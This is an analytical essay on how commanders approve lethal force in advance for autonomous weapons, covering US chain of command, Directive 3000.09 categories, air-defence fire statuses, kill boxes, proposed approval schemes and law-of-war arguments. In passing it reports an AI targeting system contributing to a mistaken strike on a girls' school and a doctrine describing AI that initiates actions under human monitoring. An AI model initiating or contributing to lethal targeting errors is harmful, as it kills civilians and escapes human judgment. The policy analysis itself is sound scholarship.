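# Approving lethal force in advance for autonomous weapons, and who may authorise fail-safe and fail-deadly behaviour

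## Who may order lethal force, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces already own some. Cherry and Johnson's 2020 article *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists several weapons with autonomous functions, including Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks radars, and an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Because such a weapon picks its targets after activation, any human permission to attack has to come earlier, before anyone knows exactly what it will hit.

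In a hypothetical case, a commander approves a strike on air-defence launchers in a wooded valley, and an armed drone sets off with an operator watching its video feed. Halfway there, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone can still fly and recognise a launcher, but nobody can redirect it or call it back.

Most of today's drones need a continuous link and crash or drift off course without it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. If the link fails, a drone with enough software on board can attack nothing (fail-safe behaviour), strike only the launcher that a person had already picked out, or look for launchers itself and attack the ones it finds (fail-deadly behaviour).

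The jammed drone raises two questions. The first is whether the commander's approval still counts when the commander can no longer correct it. The second is who was entitled to decide, before take-off, what the drone would do if jammed. Both answers depend on how the right to order lethal force reaches a drone crew, and on what kind of weapon the drone is under the rules.

### From the president to the drone crew

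Soldiers use force on behalf of a state, with permission passed down through a chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. This section uses the American chain as its example because so much of it is set out in public documents.

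Under the federal statute, published on govinfo, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. Combatant commands, such as Central Command, are the large joint headquarters that run operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Army, Navy and other services organise, train and equip forces, then provide them to the combatant commands, so the service that bought a drone does not decide whom it attacks. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, does not decide this either. He may pass along the Secretary's orders but is not in the statutory chain.

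Under *10 USC 164*, each U.S. combatant commander may direct all aspects of the command's military operations and largely decides the chain of command below them. There may be several headquarters between a four-star general and a drone crew, and the crew also divides the work. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people, with one flying the drone and a commander deciding whether to attack.

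The orders that come down this chain mostly set limits. Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority that state when, where and against whom force may be used. The Secretary of Defense approves the American standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them, according to the instruction that contains them. Commanders at all levels then write rules for their own missions, which must comply with the law and with the rules of the commanders above them. In effect, a commander can tighten the rules from above but cannot loosen them without permission. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), which the US Army produces for its lawyers, states that the full standing rules are classified Secret, so an outsider cannot check everything they contain on any weapon, including autonomous ones.

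Rules of engagement are usually tighter than the law of war. A launcher may be a lawful target but still be off limits because it stands near a border and the government does not want to provoke anyone on the other side. Cherry and Johnson argue that these rules are a good tool for controlling autonomous weapons, since a commander can use them to restrict a weapon's targets, range, time in the air and use of munitions.

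Release authority is the narrower right to order or permit the use of a particular weapon, and a stated level of command holds it. Suppose the rules of engagement let every unit attack air-defence launchers, but only the division commander may release a certain type of drone. A battalion that spots a launcher may shell it with mortars without asking, but it needs the division's permission to send the drone. Senior officers tend to keep release authority over weapons that are scarce, very destructive or politically sensitive. The argument for delegating it to lower levels is speed, because a launcher can fire and drive off before a request has gone up through two headquarters and come back.

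A commander who delegates release authority does not hand over responsibility with it. Armed forces teach this as a maxim, that one can delegate authority but never responsibility, and the law of war has a close relative of it. Cherry and Johnson place the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and to suspend a disproportionate attack, on the commander, and they have it last throughout the mission. Subordinates can share in the duty without relieving the commander of it. (Being responsible in this sense is wider than being guilty of a crime. Courts generally convict a commander for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or had reason to know of it and failed to act.)

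Does the maxim carry over from a subordinate to a machine? Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, since each has a mission, some freedom in carrying it out, and limits set by somebody else. The comparison holds for the limits but not for duties, because, as the Pentagon's law-of-war manual quoted in their article says, the rules on attacks bind persons and not weapons. Giving a lieutenant release authority adds a person who must judge the attack and can refuse to make it, but sending a drone does not. The commander who sends the drone has personally made the decision, earlier than usual and in more general terms. If the drone behaves in a certain way under jamming, somebody in the chain of command chose that behaviour, even if only by leaving the manufacturer's setting unchanged.

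### What the US directive counts as autonomous

Most discussions of these weapons take their terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Its definition of an autonomous weapon, given at the start of this section, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. The definition does not depend on AI, learning or how sophisticated the software is, so a simple machine can meet it even when a very sophisticated one does not.

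An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets, although people often think of it as only partly autonomous. Its operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. The Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If the operator can stop the drone in the valley only through a radio link that the enemy can jam, it is hard to see how the drone meets the definition of a supervised weapon, unless it stops attacking when the link is lost. The classification matters because some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass.

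A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, although nobody controls them after launch. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch. For them, the Department of Defense relies on crew tactics to make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones the operator chose. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, it would hit whatever its seeker found. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on how people intend to use it as well as on its design.

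The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class or type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. For example, an operator might study video of ten tanks of one model driving up a valley road, pick out that column and launch six munitions that select individual tanks in flight. That attack is semi-autonomous because a person chose the column. If the operator instead sent the same munitions into the valley to attack any tank of that model, the attack would be autonomous, even if they hit the same six tanks.

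The same distinction applies to the launchers. If the commander approved "the four launchers at the edge of that wood", the drone was on a semi-autonomous mission when the jamming began, and it could finish the mission without selecting a new target. If the approval was for "launchers in the valley", the drone needed to be an autonomous weapon from the start. Real cases will fall in between. For example, two of the four launchers may drive away and a different one may pull in beside the others. The definition has no rule for when a group stops being the one the operator selected.

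The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons. A mine comes close to fitting the plain wording of the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, since it detonates against whatever triggers it, without an operator.

A 2018 Chinese position paper, which Cherry and Johnson discuss, departs from the American position. It lists among the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. By these criteria, the drone in the valley would probably not count, since its operators could have recalled it until the jamming began. Cherry and Johnson consider the criteria so narrow that they cover only weapons that would be illegal anyway, and it is difficult to disagree.

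Bondar and Mande of CSIS, on the other hand, accept the test of selecting and attacking but object that officials apply it only to the flying weapon. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike could pass the same test, and they want the directive to cover it. They have a point, because a targeting error does harm whatever weapon is used. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* (2026) describes an American strike in Iran in February 2026 that killed more than 100 people at a girls' school, which the US had mistaken for a military target. An AI targeting system played some part in the planning, though the US has not released its findings on the cause. But their proposal goes too far in covering any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that flags a building for an analyst can lead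 to a kill, but if an officer then examines the evidence and orders the strike, the officer has selected the target.

The directive's wording may change soon. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The revised version had not appeared publicly by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about Washington Post reporting. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for only an update.

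### Admitting a weapon, permitting its use, selecting a target

When officials promise that a human will decide, they can mean any of three decisions, which different people make at different times.

The earliest decision is whether to admit a weapon to service, which the Department of Defense calls fielding and which makes the weapon available for operational use. For many autonomous weapons, senior Pentagon officials decide this, often years before any particular attack. They consider whether the weapon works reliably in realistic conditions, whether operators can understand it and whether it can comply with the law. They do not yet know the location or targets of any particular attack.

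A commander who holds release authority and acts within the rules of engagement authorises the use of the weapon in an operation. In the American targeting process, as Cherry and Johnson describe it, staff identify possible targets, check that they are lawful, compare the available weapons, and estimate the civilian harm each would cause. The commander then approves the attack, rejects it or approves it with changes. Cherry and Johnson read the law as forbidding the use of an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same effect with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces.

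They also say that the commander's approval stands only as long as the expected civilian harm stays proportionate, up to the moment of attack. If a surveillance aircraft sees a refugee convoy halt beside the launchers ten minutes after the drone's link is jammed, the commander has a duty to reconsider but cannot send the drone a new order.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the specific target, such as a particular launcher or column. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so any human judgment in the attack has to come from the people who approved the weapon for service and the commander who permitted its use.

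News reports often treat these decisions as one. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the title the administration now uses for the Secretary of Defense), signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster, which includes a request for legal reviews within ten days. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo does not modify the existing rules on using those weapons in operations. A unit may therefore receive its new equipment months earlier with no change in its permission to fire it. The Department of Defense also requires combatant commanders to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so a commander cannot permit uses that the senior officials did not approve.

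The most popular shorthand obscures all this. A human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a person before continuing, "on the loop" if a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the machine runs without either. Cherry and Johnson match these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but they don't match well. A fire-and-forget missile waits for nobody after launch, yet it is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target beforehand. "Out of the loop" also suggests that nobody made any decisions, although officials may have spent years reviewing the weapon and a commander may have set its area, hours and permitted targets.

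The official American wording is no more exact. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in November 2026 that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to the Hindustan Times. Neither phrase specifies which decisions a person must make. The drone over the valley had a human on the loop until the jamming started. A second later the human was out of the loop, although nobody had changed their mind about the weapon, the mission or the launchers.

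## What approving lethal force in advance means

An advance approval is a human commander's permission for attacks, given before anyone knows the particular target. It holds only within engagement limits, which are the permitted target types, area, time and number of attacks. The official phrases leave the decision open, so it is more useful to look at what a commander could write in an order. The order could be as narrow as "that launcher" or as wide as "anything in the valley that isn't ours". A wider order leaves more of the choice of target to the weapon.

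For the drone and the launchers in the wooded valley, four possible orders run from narrow to wide:

| Order | What a person has decided | What the weapon's software settles |
|---|---|---|
| One identified target: "the launcher beside the barn" | That this object is an enemy launcher and worth destroying | The flight path, and whether the object in the camera is still that launcher |
| A specific group: "the four launchers at the edge of that wood" | That these four objects are targets | Which of the four to hit, and in what order |
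| A class inside an area and period: "launchers in the valley until 15:00" | What kind of thing to attack, where and until when | Whether any launchers are there, and which objects count as launchers |
| Anything not identified as friendly: "anything in the valley that isn't ours until 15:00" | What to spare, where and until when | Whether an object is friendly; if the software finds no sign of that, the object is a target |

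The orders to attack a class of target, or anything not identified as friendly, are advance approvals in the full sense, because nobody knows at take-off which objects the drone will hit.

As with the directive's categories, a weapon's place on this scale depends partly on how people use it. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. With different orders, the same drone could presumably operate under a much wider approval.

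### When a target becomes a rule

Before approving an attack on a launcher beside a barn, a commander can ask who saw it, when, and what is parked next to it. If the approval instead covers any launcher an autonomous weapon finds in a valley, there is no particular launcher to ask about. The commander is then approving a description of a target and the software that matches objects to it.

One way to distinguish approving a target from approving a rule is to ask whether the weapon could hit something nobody had in mind and still have worked as intended. If the order was for the launcher beside the barn and the drone hits a different one, something has failed. If the order was for any launcher in the valley, hitting one that drove in after take-off counts as a success. By this test, approving an attack on a specific group of targets is still approving a target, but approving an attack on a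 class of targets is approving a rule. The US directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous attacks at the same point.

An order can cross that line when circumstances change, even if its wording stays the same. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

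The arithmetic supports Tan. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the formation could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres, less whatever the terrain rules out. After 40 minutes the circle covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the time. It may well contain other tanks, and a drone's camera is unlikely to show which ones came from the original formation. The order to attack that formation has then become, in effect, an order to attack tanks in the circle.

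The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, no longer in service, was designed to work this way. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If it found nothing when it arrived, it used radar to search the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. Work counts the missile as an autonomous weapon even though the crew had one ship in mind, and that seems right.

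Approving a rule also takes different evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher. If a valley holds four launchers and 200 trucks, a swarm with enough munitions to attack everything it recognises would hit, on average, about four launchers and two trucks, so about a third of the vehicles hit would be trucks. On a market day with 600 trucks, the same software and order would lead it to hit more trucks than launchers. To approve "launchers in the valley", a commander therefore needs to know the software's error rate and roughly how many things in the valley look a bit like launchers, a number that can be out of date within an hour.

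An order to attack anything not identified as friendly also directs the drone to attack objects that its software cannot recognise, which it would leave alone under a class order. This may be tolerable in the sky, where friendly aircraft can carry electronic identification, but it is harder to accept on the ground, where a farmer's tractor, for example, carries none.

### What armed forces already approve in advance

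Fire-and-forget weapons sit at the narrow end of the scale, although the oldest of them did some searching. Aircraft began dropping the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo in combat in May 1943. Work calls it the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomy in its attack functions. It listened for German submarines through underwater microphones around its body and steered towards them. The aircrew chose the submarine mostly by choosing where and when to drop the torpedo.

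The same goes for the CBU-105, a bomb that American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003. It glides to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find its own target. The operator has selected the group, which satisfies the US directive, and Work points out that requiring a person to approve each munition's attack would take 40 operators working within seconds. The bomb stays near the narrow end because it covers an area of only 1,500 by 500 feet, and very little can drive into that area in a few seconds.

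Air-defence crews work under much wider approvals. According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, the commander in charge of air defence, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a "weapons control status" for a particular area and time:

- Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
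- Under "weapons free", they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Under weapons hold, an order to fire usually covers one aircraft. Weapons tight approves a class of targets, and weapons free is the widest approval on the scale. A commander who declares tight or free has therefore approved a rule for choosing targets. With ordinary air defences, though, a trained crew applies that rule and decides whether to fire. A missile team under weapons free can decline to fire on an airliner that has strayed off course, and the law of war still binds the team. A crew that loses all contact with headquarters needs no new permission and keeps making its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement.

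*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes putting autonomous weapons under the same three statuses. The statuses a commander could choose from would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian shipping, the commander could set the weapons to tight or free. In downtown Tehran, the weapons would be on hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack.

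An advantage of the proposal is that a status has a name and an owner, but it leaves out the self-defence exception. Army rules of engagement have commanders protect their equipment as well as their soldiers, and an armed drone is equipment, so someone would have to state that a drone on weapons hold may not shoot at a man who points a rifle at it. The statuses are also very short orders, which work because crews have trained on the identification rules behind them. Software needs those rules in full, so a commander who says "tight" to a machine approves whatever its programmers understood by "hostile".

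Kill boxes tie advance approval to a defined area. Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first ones in the late 1970s to coordinate bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery (Fillman and DeFore, 2022, *Kill Box Update 2022*). In the 1991 Gulf War they were squares about 30 nautical miles on each side. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes the two kinds that a 2005 manual introduced. In a blue box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. In a purple box, artillery may fire as well, usually with height limits that keep shells and aircraft apart.

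Setting up a kill box arranges coordination in advance, so that a pilot can attack quickly without running into friendly shells, but it does not by itself approve any killing. The pilot still has to find a target and judge whether it is lawful. For a while, American controllers also used the boxes simply as map references and would send aircraft to one to refuel.

The approval means something different when an autonomous weapon, instead of a pilot, searches the box. After the 1991 war, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer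 search. A data link would have let operators check on the weapon, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

Work notes that Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, has an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, Michael Carey explains that the commander selects among "doctrines", which give the system more or less autonomy against different expected threats, instead of approving every interception. The system then operates within the selected doctrine. Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, regards the selection as a genuine human judgment because the commander makes it deliberately, at human speed and on the record.

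That is a class approval, and on a warship it is fairly easy to defend. The captain is on board and the crew can quickly return the system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are near. In 2003, batteries of Patriot, the Army's counterpart, shot down friendly jets. Carey doubts that the method would suit attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people for each machine, whereas the right program for a drone swarm may change from block to block. Changing the program in flight also requires a radio link, and drones are given autonomy largely because such links can be jammed.

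### Three ways to put the approval in writing

Carey also gives a good test case, in which an attack drone flies over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in a single flight. Suppose the drone's task is to destroy launchers, and jamming cuts its link soon after take-off.

Work proposes that any decision to start a sequence of actions that may kill people must be "the sole province of human intent and judgment". Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within the limits of law, area and time that its commanders have authorised. Work considers an attack to meet the standard of human judgment if it is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

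A commander who sends the drone along the whole route has made a deliberate decision. Work also requires the commander to know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether there are civilians in the area, so the commander could not ignore the village. But a commander who puts the village off limits and lets the drone hunt elsewhere for ten minutes satisfies the principle, and apparently would still satisfy it if the hunt lasted six hours. The principle ensures that somebody answers for the attack, but it leaves the content of the decision almost entirely to that person. Work also expects commanders to act if a weapon seems to be misbehaving, which they cannot do if the drone's communications are jammed.

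The principle at least excludes a machine that starts the sequence itself, but that may no longer be official thinking. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine's chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage does not permit fielding such systems, but it reverses the order that Work insists on.

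Carey thinks approval of each attack has failed as the main safeguard, because jamming cuts the links and an operator who approves a machine's suggestions in seconds gives only formal approval. Carey would have testers certify how far they trust each weapon to carry out each program. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk class, a limit on autonomy and a time window. The drone would carry this map from launch and compare it with its own position and clock. If the window closed or the drone crossed a boundary, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until somebody loaded a new designation.

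Of the three schemes, this one handles the test flight best, and it works without a radio. Over the village the ceiling is low, so a drone with an ordinary rating needs a person's approval to attack. It cannot get that approval while jammed, so it attacks nothing. The same applies in the platoon's cell. Over the empty ground, the drone may attack launchers during a set period, for example between 14:00 and 15:00.

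One gap is that Carey has the drone change its mode when the drone itself crosses a line. A drone over empty ground might recognise a "launcher" two kilometres away at the edge of the village, so the ceiling has to depend on where the target stands. A drone without satellite signals also slowly loses track of its position. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell if its navigation error exceeds what the cell can tolerate. If the drone's position may be off by 300 metres and its estimate of the target's position by another 200, the boundary should be at least 500 metres from the last house.

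Stale maps are the harder problem. The platoon may advance, or families may flee the village, onto ground marked as empty. Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". The history of kill boxes suggests how hard it will be. Fillman and DeFore report that American air planners had to use a 2004 message format that had no code for a kill box. As a result, the 2014 and 2018 manuals gave instructions that the digital systems could not carry out, and in 2021 staff still tracked the boxes' status by hand. In past large operations, headquarters may have updated the airspace order as often as 12 times a day, so a drone with the morning's copy could be several versions behind by noon.

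Carey's ceiling would still let a weapon with a high enough rating choose targets by itself, even in a cell that contains a hospital, so a great deal depends on honest certification. But every cell would have an author, a timestamp and an expiry, and after a mistake an investigator could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that act too quickly, too slowly or too far away for a commander to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operations staff, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. The directive would then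 describe the weapon, the terrain and weather, the missions it covers, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover the records the weapon keeps for later review.

Its best idea is that the value of a signature depends on how it was obtained. A medical directive carries little weight if doctors misled the patient, or if it rests on one hurried conversation. In the same way, Devitt argues, a commander who received only selected facts has not really decided anything. In a rehearsal before the drone's flight, the staff might well think of the advancing platoon or the fleeing families and work through those cases.

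Rehearsal takes time, however, and launchers may stay in place for only a few minutes. Devitt answers that the first directive for a weapon would be laborious, but that armed forces would then build up a library of directives they could adapt. Reusing directives makes expiry important, but Devitt's list of a directive's contents does not include it, even though the directive is meant for a specified period.

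Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical directives do little for the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few people foresee the choices that will come up. Devitt hopes for better from machines, which commanders can restrict to a few functions and which will not depart from what they authorised. But medical directives failed because of poor foresight, which a machine's obedience doesn't correct. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, whereas a jammed drone has nobody to do this. And because a commander makes decisions about the people in the village, rather than about their own body as a patient does, there are further legal and moral objections.

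### What an approval has to state

A commander has made a real decision if the order contains enough for someone else to check it, and if different facts would have led to a different order. Judging by the practices and proposals above, it should state at least the following:

1. The commander who approves, the release authority that this commander holds, and the time of approval.
2. The targets, whether one object, a specific group or a class. For a class, the order should also give the software version that will recognise it and the error rate in similar terrain.
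3. The area in which a target may stand, with a margin for navigation error, and any places inside it where the weapon may not attack.
4. What the commander believed about civilians and friendly troops in that area, with the source and the hour of the information. Without this, nobody can later tell a reasonable forecast from a guess.
5. The largest number of attacks. In the valley with 200 trucks, a limit of four would at least keep the swarm from working through its mistakes.
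6. Whether the weapon may fire to protect itself.
7. How somebody can withdraw the approval, and until when. The U.S. Army gives its air defenders two stop orders. "Hold fire" means stopping even missiles in flight if that is technically possible, and "cease fire" lets those missiles carry on. A commander should know which of these the weapon can obey, and that after jamming it may be neither.
8. An expiry time that the weapon can check on its own clock, and any events that end the approval sooner, such as far more traffic than expected. The time should depend on how quickly the information about civilians and friendly troops goes stale, which may be minutes on a busy road and hours in open sea. The order also has to state what the weapon does afterwards, since it will still be in the air and armed. The 2012 version of the US directive, which Work quotes, required a weapon that could not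 finish in the intended time to stop or to ask an operator before continuing. A jammed drone cannot ask.

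## Whether lethal force may be approved in advance

An order can state its targets, area, expiry time and everything else a reviewer might ask for, and still be an order that nobody should give. The case for letting commanders approve lethal force in advance has four premises:

1. The law of war binds the people who plan and decide attacks, not their weapons.
2. A commander can judge before launch whether an attack will be lawful.
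3. The facts behind that judgment will still hold when the weapon strikes.
4. A named person answers for the result.

If all four are true, the delay between the order and the explosion makes no legal difference. Critics dispute each of them, and some say that a machine should not kill people even if all four are true.

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These six must still follow the parts that are also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC),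 the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, lists the duty to cancel an unlawful attack among these customary rules. The argument therefore applies to American commanders nearly as much as to British ones, even though the United States objects to many of the Protocol's provisions, as two US Army lawyers note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

### The law binds people

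The Protocol's duties of precaution fall on those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks, according to *Principle of precautions*, a guide by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. A commander who approves an attack in advance is deciding on it, so the duties apply to the commander. The objection concerns the people who carry out attacks. A rifleman sees the target and can hold his fire, but when the drone in the valley finds a launcher after losing its link, nobody can do the same.

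The ICRC argued in *Autonomous weapons* (2021) that people who must apply the law during an attack may be unable to, because the weapon fires at whatever fits its "target profile", a general description of a type of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that laws written for human decisions do not cover this kind of targeting, and calls for rules that consider more than what any individual intended.

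In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood replies that a weapon cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence and only people act. A shell following its arc and a drone comparing images are both executing a process that somebody started. On this view, whoever launches the drone carries out the attack, and every duty falls on a person. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and to define the human judgment it expects throughout the process.

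Wood seems right about who acts, but that makes the launch harder to justify. If launching is the attack, the launch has to meet the rules for attacks, and Article 51 of the Protocol forbids any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. A commander who sends a drone against "the launcher beside the barn" has such an objective. A commander who orders attacks on "launchers in the valley until 15:00" has no particular launcher in mind, so the order is defensible only if there is good reason to believe launchers are there. Sending an armed drone to find out whether the valley contains anything worth attacking is much closer to firing blindly.

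### Whether a commander can judge the attack before launch

Three rules govern the commander's judgment. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. None of these rules forbids an attack merely because civilians will probably die.

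Officers make such judgments before every artillery strike, so making them early is not unusual. The dispute is over whether officers can make them for a weapon that will choose its own targets. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, sets out the positions in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019). Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that no fully autonomous weapon could comply with the law. It reasoned that fighters in many recent wars have worn no uniforms, so soldiers have had to recognise them by their apparent intentions. Reading intentions, it argued, takes some understanding of emotions, which machines lack. Michael Schmitt and Army officer Jeffrey Thurnher answer that autonomous weapons are only the latest generation of military technology. Commanders can use them unlawfully, as they can any weapon, but nothing about the weapons, they say, makes every use unlawful.

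Wood takes the same side and leaves most of the judgement to the commander. In a war between regular armies, much of distinction consists of recognising objects, and software can learn to recognise a tank, though it may also mistake a bulldozer for one. That risk may well make it illegal to use the weapon beside a building site, but it does not make the weapon itself illegal. Whether a particular use is legal depends on how much the enemy's tanks matter, whether a weapon less prone to such mistakes is available, and how many bulldozers are likely to be nearby.

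Wood's hardest case is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside. Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, given the importance of the building. A guided bomb would kill everyone in it. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them all, but it would also kill three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the drone does not break the rule of distinction, even though it singles out civilians and the bomb does not, because the commander directs both weapons at the same headquarters and a bomb cannot distinguish at all.

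This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only a machine that never errs could be lawful. It works because the commander in the example knows who is in the building, how often the software errs, and that the drone will attack only there. Even with that knowledge, the timing of the attack matters, because the office block next door holds a few dozen workers during office hours and none at other times. If the drone might enter the wrong building, an order that is acceptable at midnight could be disastrous at ten in the morning.

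The retired US Air Force general David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects autonomous weapons to make fewer identification errors than people, because software does not get tired, hungry or frightened and a drone can watch a target for hours. That is plausible for errors that come from fatigue or haste. But Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they can select targets. By that reasoning, landmines would not be indiscriminate either, yet Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, describes anti-personnel mines in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026) as an old form of autonomous weapon that states banned because it is indiscriminate.

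Heller (2023), a legal scholar, complains that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake that soldiers made in combat. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

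Ramos concludes from the firefight that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The firefight alone does not support his conclusion, because a human made the mistake and nobody can say what a machine would have done. Software given the same intercepts and sightings might have recommended the same attack, though Ramos thinks it might have helped by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions.

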